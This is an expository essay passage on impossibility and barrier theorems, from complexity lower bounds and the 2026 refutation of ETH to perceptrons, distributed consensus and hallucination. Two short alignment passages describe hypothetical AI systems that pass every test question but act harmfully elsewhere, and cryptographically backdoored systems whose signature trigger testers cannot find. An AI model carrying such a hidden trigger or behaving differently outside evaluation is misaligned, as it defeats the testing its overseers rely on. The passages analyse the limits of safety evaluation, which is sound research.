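Leslie Valiant turned this contrast into a conjecture in 1979. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the definitions. An *algebraic circuit* builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication. VP contains the families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, and that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains the polynomials that we get by taking a polynomial in VP and adding up its values over all settings of some extra zero-or-one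 variables. The permanent is in VNP, and Valiant showed that it is among the hardest polynomials there, so VP and VNP are equal exactly when the permanent is in VP. (This holds in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where adding and subtracting are the same and the permanent is just the determinant.)

For a long time, known lower bounds were very far from this. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) describes a closely related problem, which is how large a table of variables and constants must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of an n-by-n table. The best lower bound was n²/2 rows, or 5,000 for n = 100.

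On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that the permanent needs algebraic circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant. OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs have versions in Lean. Anthropic's bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)). The exponent grows slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. If c were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the exponent would be about 2.7 for a table with a million rows and would reach 10 only at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, reports that OpenAI improved its bound a day later, replacing (log n)^(5/4) with (log n)²/(log log n)².

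Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, offers a first reading of how the proofs get past the known barriers. Both seem to compress something in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with a diagonalization, which should take them outside the natural proofs barrier. They would not need a testable property that most polynomials share, because their target is a polynomial constructed to disagree with every small circuit. Diagonalization alone tends to produce targets that are very hard to compute, since the construction has to consider every one of those circuits. The compression presumably brings the target down into VNP. Computational Complexity describes Anthropic's proof in more detail, as a split into two cases, one handled by diagonalization and the other by an argument about rank (a measure of how many simple pieces something breaks into).

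This reading is tentative. Aaronson adds that there is probably also an explanation of how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of relativization, but he cannot yet give it. It was also already less certain that the natural proofs barrier applied to algebraic circuits, because there is weaker evidence for pseudorandom polynomials than for pseudorandom functions.

The proofs do not settle P versus NP, because separating P from NP requires a technique that can handle ordinary circuits. Computational Complexity points out that algebraic circuits may be much weaker. For example, a computer can try random numbers to quickly test whether an algebraic circuit always computes zero, while the corresponding question for ordinary circuits is NP-complete (as hard as any problem in NP), even with only two layers.

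### Ceilings for matrix multiplication

Some barriers are numerical, such as those for ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Until 2026, the best upper bounds on ω came from Strassen's *laser method*. As *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains, the method starts from a small computation that needs unusually few operations for its size. Many copies of it combine into a large computation containing many matrix multiplications, but these overlap and cannot all be used at once. The laser method deletes parts of the large computation until the remaining matrix multiplications no longer overlap.

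The deletions weaken the bound on ω by a measurable amount. For Strassen's original starting point, whose size q we can choose, the method gives 4 × q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. With q = 5, this gives ω < 2.479. If the pieces could merge into one large multiplication, the left side would be (2q)^ω, and q = 3 would give ω < 2.322. Strassen couldn't merge them because a label that serves as a row number in one piece serves as a column number in another.

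In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd used a better family of starting points to lower the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.3755. Li notes that every improvement for more than three decades afterward came from finer analysis of the same family. Those improvements lowered the bound to 2.371177.

In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed why progress on the exponent of matrix multiplication was so slow. They proved that a broad generalization of the laser method cannot give a bound below 2.3078 when applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd family. In 2018 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved that a wider class of methods cannot reach 2 when applied to a family that includes the Coppersmith–Winograd one. In 2019 Alman proved that a still wider class cannot give a bound below 2.16805 when applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd family.

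OpenAI's October 2026 bound of 9/4 (2.25) is below the 2015 ceiling and above the 2019 one. A September paper had already reached 2.258 using the smallest member of the Coppersmith–Winograd family, so the starting point had not been the obstacle. The new technique merges overlapping pieces that have the same shape, even when their labels have different roles. Li shows that this step alone improves Strassen's bound from 2.479 to 2.322, which Strassen could not reach. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the laser method keeps at most one of the blocks that share a variable, while the new construction keeps all of them with a fixed overhead. The October proof also replaced the Coppersmith–Winograd family with ordinary polynomial multiplication, to which ceilings for that family do not apply.

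About two weeks later, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved a new barrier in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. They listed the ingredients of the 9/4 proof and the rules for combining them, and showed that no combination gives a smaller exponent. In November OpenAI proved that no method can, so 9/4 turned out to be a limit of the problem itself, whereas 2.3078 had been a limit only of the laser method. The two barrier theorems, for the laser method and for the 9/4 proof, look much alike, and a reader in October could not have told from the theorem of Amanov and colleagues whether someone would get past 9/4.

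### What a barrier justifies

A barrier theorem justifies dropping every method with a certain property and looking for methods without it. For example, if a proposed proof of P ≠ NP relativizes, we know it contains a mistake before we find it, and we know no patch will help unless it adds a step that doesn't relativize. The barrier gives no reason to think that P = NP, and it doesn't guarantee that a method without the property will work.

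A barrier theorem for alignment would need a property that the failed techniques share and that people can check. One such property is "It uses only the system's answers to test questions", since anyone can see from a technique's description what information it uses. Supporters and critics of a technique will disagree about whether "It doesn't address the hard part of the problem" applies, so that property would not be suitable.

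The theorem would also need a proof that this property causes the failure. Failed techniques always have many things in common. Most recent failures in alignment involve language models, for example, but this does not show that language models caused them.

A simple case shows what such a proof might look like. Suppose a technique accepts or rejects AI systems based only on their answers to a fixed list of a million test questions. For any harmless system it accepts, we can describe another that gives the same answers to those questions but a harmful answer to some other question. The technique must accept both, so no technique of this kind can accept a harmless system and also guarantee that every system it accepts is harmless, whatever its scoring rule. As in Baker, Gill and Solovay's argument, the method does the same thing in two situations that call for different answers.

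This small theorem covers only guarantees, and the harmful system might be very unlikely to arise in practice, so someone who only wants to lower the risk can keep using the tests. Anyone who needs a guarantee should look for techniques that use other information, such as the system's internal workings, or that restrict the questions the system will ever receive.

Li, Xun and colleagues proved a limit for debates with fragile arguments. The result has the right form for a barrier because it covers every protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions. Researchers can try to do better by finding protocols that use human judgment in some other way, or by training debaters to make arguments that still hold when a few of their parts are wrong.

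## Impossibility proofs that rest on an unproved assumption

The natural proofs barrier holds only if strong pseudorandom functions exist, which nobody has proved. Most claims in computer science that a task is infeasible also rest on an unproved assumption. Researchers cannot yet prove outright that such tasks take a long time, so they prove that a fast method for the task would also give a fast method for another problem they believe is hard.

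### How a reduction works

A *reduction* is a translation that turns a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another. Many reductions start from *3-SAT*. An input to 3-SAT consists of n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule is a list of up to three options, such as "switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches makes at least one option true in every rule.

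We can translate 3-SAT into the problem of finding a group of mutual friends. Take three switches and three short rules:

- A is on, or B is on.
- A is off, or C is on.
- B is off, or C is off.

We create one person for each option, six in total. Two people are friends if they come from different rules and don't contradict each other, so "A on" and "C on" are friends but "A on" and "A off" are not. We then look for three mutual friends, such as "A on," "C on" and "B off." They come from three different rules and don't conflict, so together they describe a setting that satisfies every rule. Conversely, any setting that satisfies every rule gives three mutual friends, because we can pick one true option from each rule.

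With 100 rules of three options each, the network has 300 people, and a computer can build it by comparing 44,850 pairs. A fast way to find 100 mutual friends among 300 people would then solve 3-SAT with 100 rules. So if 3-SAT is hard, finding groups of mutual friends is hard too. Translating in the other direction, from friendship networks to 3-SAT, would show only that finding these groups is no harder than 3-SAT.

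### Sharing the evidence

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability problems like this one. Researchers have since found reductions from 3-SAT to many other problems in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these would give one for all of them. Someone who spends ten years failing to find a fast algorithm for scheduling has therefore failed to find one for 3-SAT and for the groups-of-friends problem. Each failure is some evidence that P ≠ NP, and so for every result that depends on that assumption.

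Some assumptions have much less of this support. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which Gasarch drafted about two years before publishing it, compares several of them. For P ≠ NP, the draft cites the many failed attempts to disprove it. It also cites an argument Gasarch found more compelling, that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Another problem it discusses is 3SUM, which is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The known algorithm took about n² steps, and most researchers believed no algorithm could lower the exponent. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to have faster algorithms if and only if 3SUM does, and no theorem connected 3SUM to a whole class like NP.

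Sharing an assumption also has a cost, since a single disproof removes the support from every result built on it.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP is too weak an assumption for many purposes. It rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT but allows one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. For 100 switches, that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or a few hours of computing, whereas trying every setting takes about 10³⁰ steps.

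In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of switches. If c were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra switches. A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, in which rules may have up to k options. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, which means that for long rules no algorithm does much better than trying every setting.

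Researchers used these assumptions to derive specific lower bounds. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) lists some of these bounds. For instance, ETH implies that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time exponential in n.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that ETH is false. For every fixed k, its algorithm counts the settings that satisfy m rules on n switches in time (n+m)^(O(1)) × 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), where O(...) hides constant factors. Because log log n/√log n shrinks toward zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. This refutes ETH and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH.

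Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had independently found such an algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both companies' results have Lean proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to help check and study OpenAI's proof of the refutation.

### How the algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. Like the proof of IP = PSPACE, the algorithm turns logic into polynomials and evaluates them at values other than 0 and 1.

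Counting solutions is much easier when a puzzle splits into independent parts. If 100 switches form two groups of 50 and no rule involves both groups, a computer can count the solutions for each group and multiply, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split, so the algorithm introduces a number T that gradually changes which switches the rules depend on. T = 0 gives the original puzzle, and at certain other values the puzzle nearly splits.

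A puzzle has three switches, each on (1) or off (0), and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on." Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules, but because the rules share switch 2, we can't find that total by counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying. If we replace switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3, then at T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3. Switches 1 and 2 then have three settings that satisfy the first rule, and switch 3 has one that satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

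For other values of T the total is 5 − 2T, a straight line. Its height at T = 1 is 3 and its slope is −2, which is enough to work out that its height at T = 0 is 5. The algorithm does the same with more complicated curves, for which it needs several values of T and also the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. Those rates take a lot of computation because they involve more than one team. The algorithm also can't separate the teams completely, so it has to go through the possible values of a few summaries, such as how many switches in a team are on. Most of the proof is about keeping the amount of computation low for all of these steps at once. OpenAI proves its best bound by a different method, which combines small tables along a network.

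### What fell and what stood

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every setting. The version with the best bound tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The version in the main text tries every setting below 2^(10^10) variables. Szeider points out that every lower bound conditional on ETH or SETH now has a false premise, but that the algorithm saves no time on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

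Dias and Lima asked how large an input must be before the proof guarantees any saving. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant hidden in the exponent. If that constant were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10¹²⁶ switches. Dias and Lima also traced the constants through the proof of the best bound. When the number of rules per switch is limited, the guarantee beats trying every setting only if the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

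Better versions may lower these thresholds, but probably not enough to matter. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) argues, using a simplified model of the computation required, that no algorithm of this general design gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method will never beat the software people already use.

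None of this proves that 3-SAT is hard in practice, because a different kind of algorithm might still be fast. ETH doesn't imply it either. If c were one millionth, 2^(cn) would be only 1,024 for ten million switches, so ETH could be true even if a very useful algorithm existed.

As Fortnow notes, a false premise doesn't make the conclusions drawn from it false. We have to check each one, and some have held up better than others.

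The bound for groups of friends is false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists independent set, the problem of finding the largest group with no two friends, among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms. Swapping friends and strangers turns it into the problem of finding the largest group in which everyone is friends.

The new algorithm doesn't help with other problems, because translating them into 3-SAT takes too many variables. Fortnow gives the example of the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour through n cities, for which the best algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes a similar obstacle for problems whose solution must be connected. A natural way of expressing connectedness needs on the order of n log n variables, and the saving is too small to make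 up for the extra ones.

Many other lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, which rules out 2^(n^0.99), for example. The new algorithm is too slow to refute this hypothesis. One bound that survives concerns the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a map whose roads don't cross. A known reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a map with about s² points. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.49) steps on n points would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the older hypothesis rules out. ETH gave a slightly stronger bound, ruling out anything substantially faster than 2^(√n).

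Where the older hypothesis is too weak to prove the old conclusion, some researchers want to assume that conclusion directly. Consider a table of k rows with k people in each, and the task of choosing one person from each row so that all k are friends with each other. Trying every choice takes k^k attempts, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), nobody knows how to use the new algorithms to improve on this, and Szeider proposes keeping the old bound as a separate hypothesis. The proposal is reasonable, but the evidence for this hypothesis is much weaker than the evidence for ETH once seemed, because failures to find faster algorithms for other problems no longer support it through ETH.

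### What Fortnow and Vardi disagreed about

Computer scientists have discussed the risk of relying on such assumptions. In 2016 Moshe Vardi published a letter titled *The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions*. Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field cannot prove strong lower bounds without assumptions. Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger ones, including SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, but argued that nobody was likely to refute them soon, so they were still good evidence that the problems depending on them are very hard.

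The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) lasted another ten years and eight months, so the prediction was arguably right. But the reasoning behind it is weak, because people may fail to disprove an assumption for a long time simply for lack of the right methods.

By Fortnow's account, Vardi's letter was mostly about press reports that oversold theoretical results. One example was the supposed impossibility, which depended on SETH, of improving on the standard algorithm for edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. Another was László Babai's new algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. It was a major theoretical advance, but *waves hazards and guesses* (2016) reports that Babai said it could not compete with existing software.

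The events of 2026 support Vardi's distinction between theoretical and practical efficiency. Brunner and colleagues cite a WIRED headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant" after ETH was disproved, although most of the lower bounds they examine survive with slightly smaller exponents. Two other assumptions in Gasarch's draft were disproved by even smaller margins. Anthropic found an algorithm that solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps instead of n², and one that finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in about n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead.

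### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, turned out to be true. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, a rule might require y to be three hours later than x on a clock. Checking whether all the rules can hold together is easy, because we can guess one value and follow the links. The conjecture is that puzzles become hard when a few rules must fail. For every ε > 0 there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can hold together from puzzles where at most a fraction ε can. (*NP-hard* means that a polynomial-time method would give one for every problem in NP.)

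Many results about approximation depended on this conjecture. Suppose a museum wants to place as few guards as possible at junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. A simple method is to pick any unguarded corridor, put guards at both ends, and repeat. This uses at most twice the minimum number of guards, because every solution needs a guard at one end or both of each corridor picked. Researchers had proved that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2, such as 1.99, is NP-hard.

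Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version in Lean. The result about guards, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below 2, now depends only on P ≠ NP. People looking for such a method therefore have a much stronger reason to stop.

Fortnow's 2016 post gave the same warning about SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture. One turned out false and the other true. Gasarch, who had favored all four assumptions, gives the final score as "1-for-4."

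### Alignment results that assume secure cryptography

Some impossibility results about AI systems rest on an unproved assumption. Suppose a developer builds a system that behaves well unless its input contains a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who finds an input that triggers the bad behavior has produced a valid signature without the key. So if nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, nobody can find the trigger in that time just by testing the system. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described hidden backdoors of this kind in 2022.

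Such a result must state its assumption precisely, because one hardness assumption can be false while a related one is true. Secure signatures, for example, require more than P ≠ NP, which concerns only the hardest inputs, whereas a signature scheme needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to attack. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was refuted in October, which removed the premise of any alignment theorem that assumes it but not of theorems that assume only P ≠ NP. After the refutation, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95%.

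We should also ask who has tried to break the assumption. Signatures protect payments and software updates, so thieves and governments have had good reasons to attack the common schemes for decades. If a paper introduces a new assumption to prove a theorem, perhaps only its authors have tried to break it. Even long scrutiny by experts is not conclusive, since ETH survived 27 years of it. Attempts by AI systems now count too, though a failed attempt is weak evidence. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's October release solved under 10% of the problems given to the AI, so most of the questions stayed open whether or not people had guessed the right answer.

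The last thing to check is whether the practical conclusion would still hold if the assumption were false. If someone found a way to forge signatures that was no faster than exhaustive search for sizes below 2^131,071 bits, the theorem about backdoors would lose its premise, but testers would be no better off. A forgery method that runs in an afternoon would remove the practical obstacle too. The practical conclusion can also fail while the assumption holds, because the argument about signatures covers only testers who give the system inputs and observe its outputs. Someone who can read the system's code might find the part that checks signatures and delete it without forging anything.

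## Correct theorems that were taken to prove too much

An impossibility theorem can mislead people even when its proof is correct and depends on no unproved conjecture. Physicists call such results no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021) notes in *No-go Theorems* that they have stopped whole research programs, and concludes that scientists have often drawn the wrong lessons from them. A common mistake is to apply a theorem to methods, inputs or goals that its proof doesn't cover.

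### Perceptrons and the networks that came after them

A *perceptron* is a simple device for recognizing patterns, named by Frank Rosenblatt in the 1950s. It runs many small tests on an image, multiplies each result by a weight, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that if each test uses only a small patch of the image, no perceptron can determine whether a figure is in one piece.

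The figures for the proof can be drawn as three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go to the top, the bottom bar is loose, so the perceptron's total must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left link down connects the whole figure, so this must raise the total past the threshold. Moving only the right link down must do the same. Because no test covers both ends, moving both links down raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the perceptron classifies the figure as connected even though the top bar is now loose.

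The proof covers every choice of weights, so no learning procedure can help. Tests that look at more points can help, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points, some of them must each look at many hundreds of points.

These perceptrons have one layer of adjustable weights. Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert considered networks with several layers and reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile." They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. They knew that extra layers could represent patterns that one layer could not, but nobody had a good way to train them. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalls that people read the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when it had shown "something much less than this." He concedes that the book misled readers by suggesting that one-layer networks were central to the field.

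*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) answered the challenge. One of its examples is a network that outputs "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs is on, which a one-layer network cannot do. The network has a hidden unit that turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit adds the two inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 0.5. The total is 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are.

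Rumelhart and colleagues also showed how to train such networks. Their method, now called backpropagation, compares the output with the right answer, works backward through the layers to find how each weight affected the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. They couldn't guarantee that this would succeed, because training can get stuck at weights that no small change improves. In their experiments this rarely mattered. Developers still train large language models with backpropagation.

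The theorems about single-layer perceptrons remain true. Minsky and Papert were wrong about a different family of machines, but they had labeled that conclusion as a guess. Papert writes that even for simple perceptrons, they sometimes needed years to prove one of their intuitions or find the flaw in it.

### Hard in the worst case, manageable in practice

*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) studies a network with n on/off inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. The problem is to decide whether any weights make the network answer every example in a given list correctly. Blum and Rivest proved this NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method always succeeds. They took the result as evidence that training is intrinsically difficult, and expected methods such as backpropagation to run slowly.

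By 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The theorem still held. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that finding weights with an error below a given limit is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Researchers expect that problem to be harder than anything in NP.

The theorem concerns the hardest lists of examples and finding weights for one particular small network. Someone training a network usually has ordinary data and would accept any network that fits it well. Blum and Rivest themselves showed that the choice of network matters. One version of their three-node network is also NP-complete to train. But if we add the product of every pair of inputs as an extra input, a one-layer perceptron can fit any examples that this network can, and a computer can find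 its weights in polynomial time. For 100 inputs, this adds 4,950 products.

Larger networks are also easier to fit in practice. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on 50,000 images with random ones, and a network with about 1.6 million weights still learned every label. The theorem still matters to anyone who needs a guarantee, because if P ≠ NP, no efficient method always finds the best weights for a given network.

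Satisfiability, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of rules, is also NP-complete. Yet engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, with formulas that can contain millions of variables. Most solvers set one variable, follow the consequences, and continue until they reach a contradiction. They then work out which choices caused it and add a rule that forbids that combination, so one failure can eliminate a huge number of settings.

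In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this approach on the open mathematical question of whether we can color the whole numbers up to 7,825 red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ colorings, but 800 processors showed in about two days that none works.

Solvers still fail on some much smaller formulas. One encodes the false claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes with at most one in each, and it has only 380 variables. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the kind of reasoning most solvers use, the number of steps needed to refute such a formula grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Solvers also fail to break well-designed codes. In a November 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that we are running out of practical problems that still need P = NP, and named code-breaking as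 the exception.

The halting theorem has led to the same mistake. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that people write most real programs so that it is easy to see they stop. For example, a program must stop if each of its loops repeats a fixed number of times. In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko described a tool called Terminator, which could handle more than 20,000 lines of code, and tested it on Windows device drivers. To show that a loop stops, Terminator looks for quantities that keep falling as the loop runs and cannot fall forever. As the theorem requires, it cannot give an answer for every program.

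Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* explains that real problems often have regularities that make them easier than the worst case, but warns that some theorems of this kind matter in practice. Well-designed codes lack such regularities because their designers want solvers to fail.

### Agreement between computers

A bank that keeps its records on several computers needs them to agree on the order of transactions. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take any length of time and even one computer may crash. The other computers cannot distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. In the proof, the computers start in a situation where either decision is still possible. Whenever the next message would settle the decision, some pattern of delays leads to another undecided situation,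 so the computers may never decide.

The theorem assumes that computers cannot make random choices. Without its conditions, it would mean that nobody can build a reliable distributed database. In 1983, the year the theorem first appeared at a conference, Michael Ben-Or published a protocol that does use random choices. When the computers cannot settle on a value, they flip coins and try again. If delays don't depend on the coins, five computers have at least a 1 in 16 chance in each round of all getting the same value, after which they decide. The chance that 200 rounds all fail is at most about 1 in 400,000.

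Another solution relies on timing. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol never lets two computers decide differently, and it finishes once messages arrive promptly for long enough. The theorem still matters in practice because such a system can stall when the network is unreliable. Its designers accept occasional delays to prevent contradictory records. In a 1989 passage reprinted in *What good are impossibility results*, Lynch observed that most developers keep trying even after someone proves their goal impossible, often because they can adjust the goal somewhat.

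Overlooking a resource can also make a safeguard seem stronger than it is. Lipton describes a 1984 scheme by Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard for exchanging secret keys using single photons. It came with a proof from quantum mechanics that nobody could eavesdrop undetected. But the proof did not cover light sources that occasionally emit several photons at once, which allow an eavesdropper to keep one photon and let the others through.

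### Hidden variables in quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists wondered whether particles have further properties, called *hidden variables*, that determine each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics, and for decades many physicists considered the question settled.

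Von Neumann's proof assumes that the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages. This is true of every quantum state, but von Neumann also applied it to hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result, so that each quantity's average is its value. A particle's spin along one direction is +1 or −1 in suitable units, and so is its spin along a perpendicular direction. Measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics defines as the sum of these two always gives √2 or −√2. No two numbers that are each +1 or −1 add up to either, so under this assumption the hypothetical states cannot exist.

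Von Neumann's assumption was stronger than it needed to be. Physicists measure the sum of two spins with a separate experiment in a diagonal direction, rather than measuring each spin and adding the results. Hidden variables need to reproduce the addition rule only for averages over many particles, not for each particle. Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935, but few physicists noticed. In 1952 David Bohm constructed a theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them, and it gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. John Bell explained in 1966 why Bohm's theory was compatible with von Neumann's mathematics.

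Jeffrey Bub (2010) and Dennis Dieks (2017) argue that von Neumann meant to exclude only hidden variables that keep the quantum way of representing quantities, and that later readers exaggerated the result. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that von Neumann did make an oversight. On either view, the theorem gave no reason to stop looking for theories like Bohm's.

Part of the old conclusion follows from a better premise. In 1964 Bell proved that hidden-variable theories cannot reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics if distant events have no immediate influence on each other. Experiments have since confirmed the quantum predictions. Bohm's theory is consistent with these results because it allows such influences.

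Physicists can also get around a theorem by replacing the mathematical structure it assumes. Dardashti discusses attempts to combine the symmetries of space and time with those that relate different kinds of particles. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that only a trivial combination was possible, but they assumed that the symmetries formed a particular algebraic structure. A more general structure allowed other combinations, known as supersymmetry. The assumption had looked like ordinary mathematical notation, so people were less likely to question it than they would a claim about physics.

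### Hiding how a program works

An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand the code. Under the strictest standard, a person with the rewritten code learns nothing beyond what they could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this standard for all programs.

Barak and colleagues' proof uses a program that reveals its secrets to anyone who has its code. Suppose program A outputs a secret number when given a certain password, and 0 otherwise. Program B takes another program as input, runs it on the same password, and reveals everything if the result is the secret number. Someone who can only run A and B will almost certainly never guess the password, but someone with A's code can feed it to B. This works however scrambled the code is, because the scrambled code still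 gives the same outputs. Barak and colleagues then combined A and B into one program.

The result discouraged work on general-purpose obfuscation for about a decade. In 2009 a commenter on Lipton's essay already listed code obfuscation among the impossibility results that people overstated. The 2001 paper had suggested a weaker standard, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Under this standard, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which one the scrambled code came from.

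Indistinguishability obfuscation appears to guarantee very little, but after Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a construction in 2013, cryptographers found that it was enough for much of what they had wanted from obfuscation. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built a version whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

The 2001 theorem still rules out any product that can hide everything about an arbitrary program. People mistakenly assumed that useful applications required this ability. The known constructions are far too slow for ordinary software, but that is a separate problem.

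### Must language models make things up?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that models that predict text well should be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result.

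Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then by a standard estimate about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for these people too, and will nearly always be wrong. If s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 99% the error rate is at least

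s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

δ measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from those of the training text. With s = 20% and N = 100 million, the bound is about 18% minus δ.

Other researchers drew a broader conclusion, as in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues answer with a counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it answers only questions it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the program doesn't imitate its training text, so δ is large. The first stage of training, which teaches a model to predict text, keeps δ small, but later stages don't have to. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for *base models*, which have been through only the first stage.

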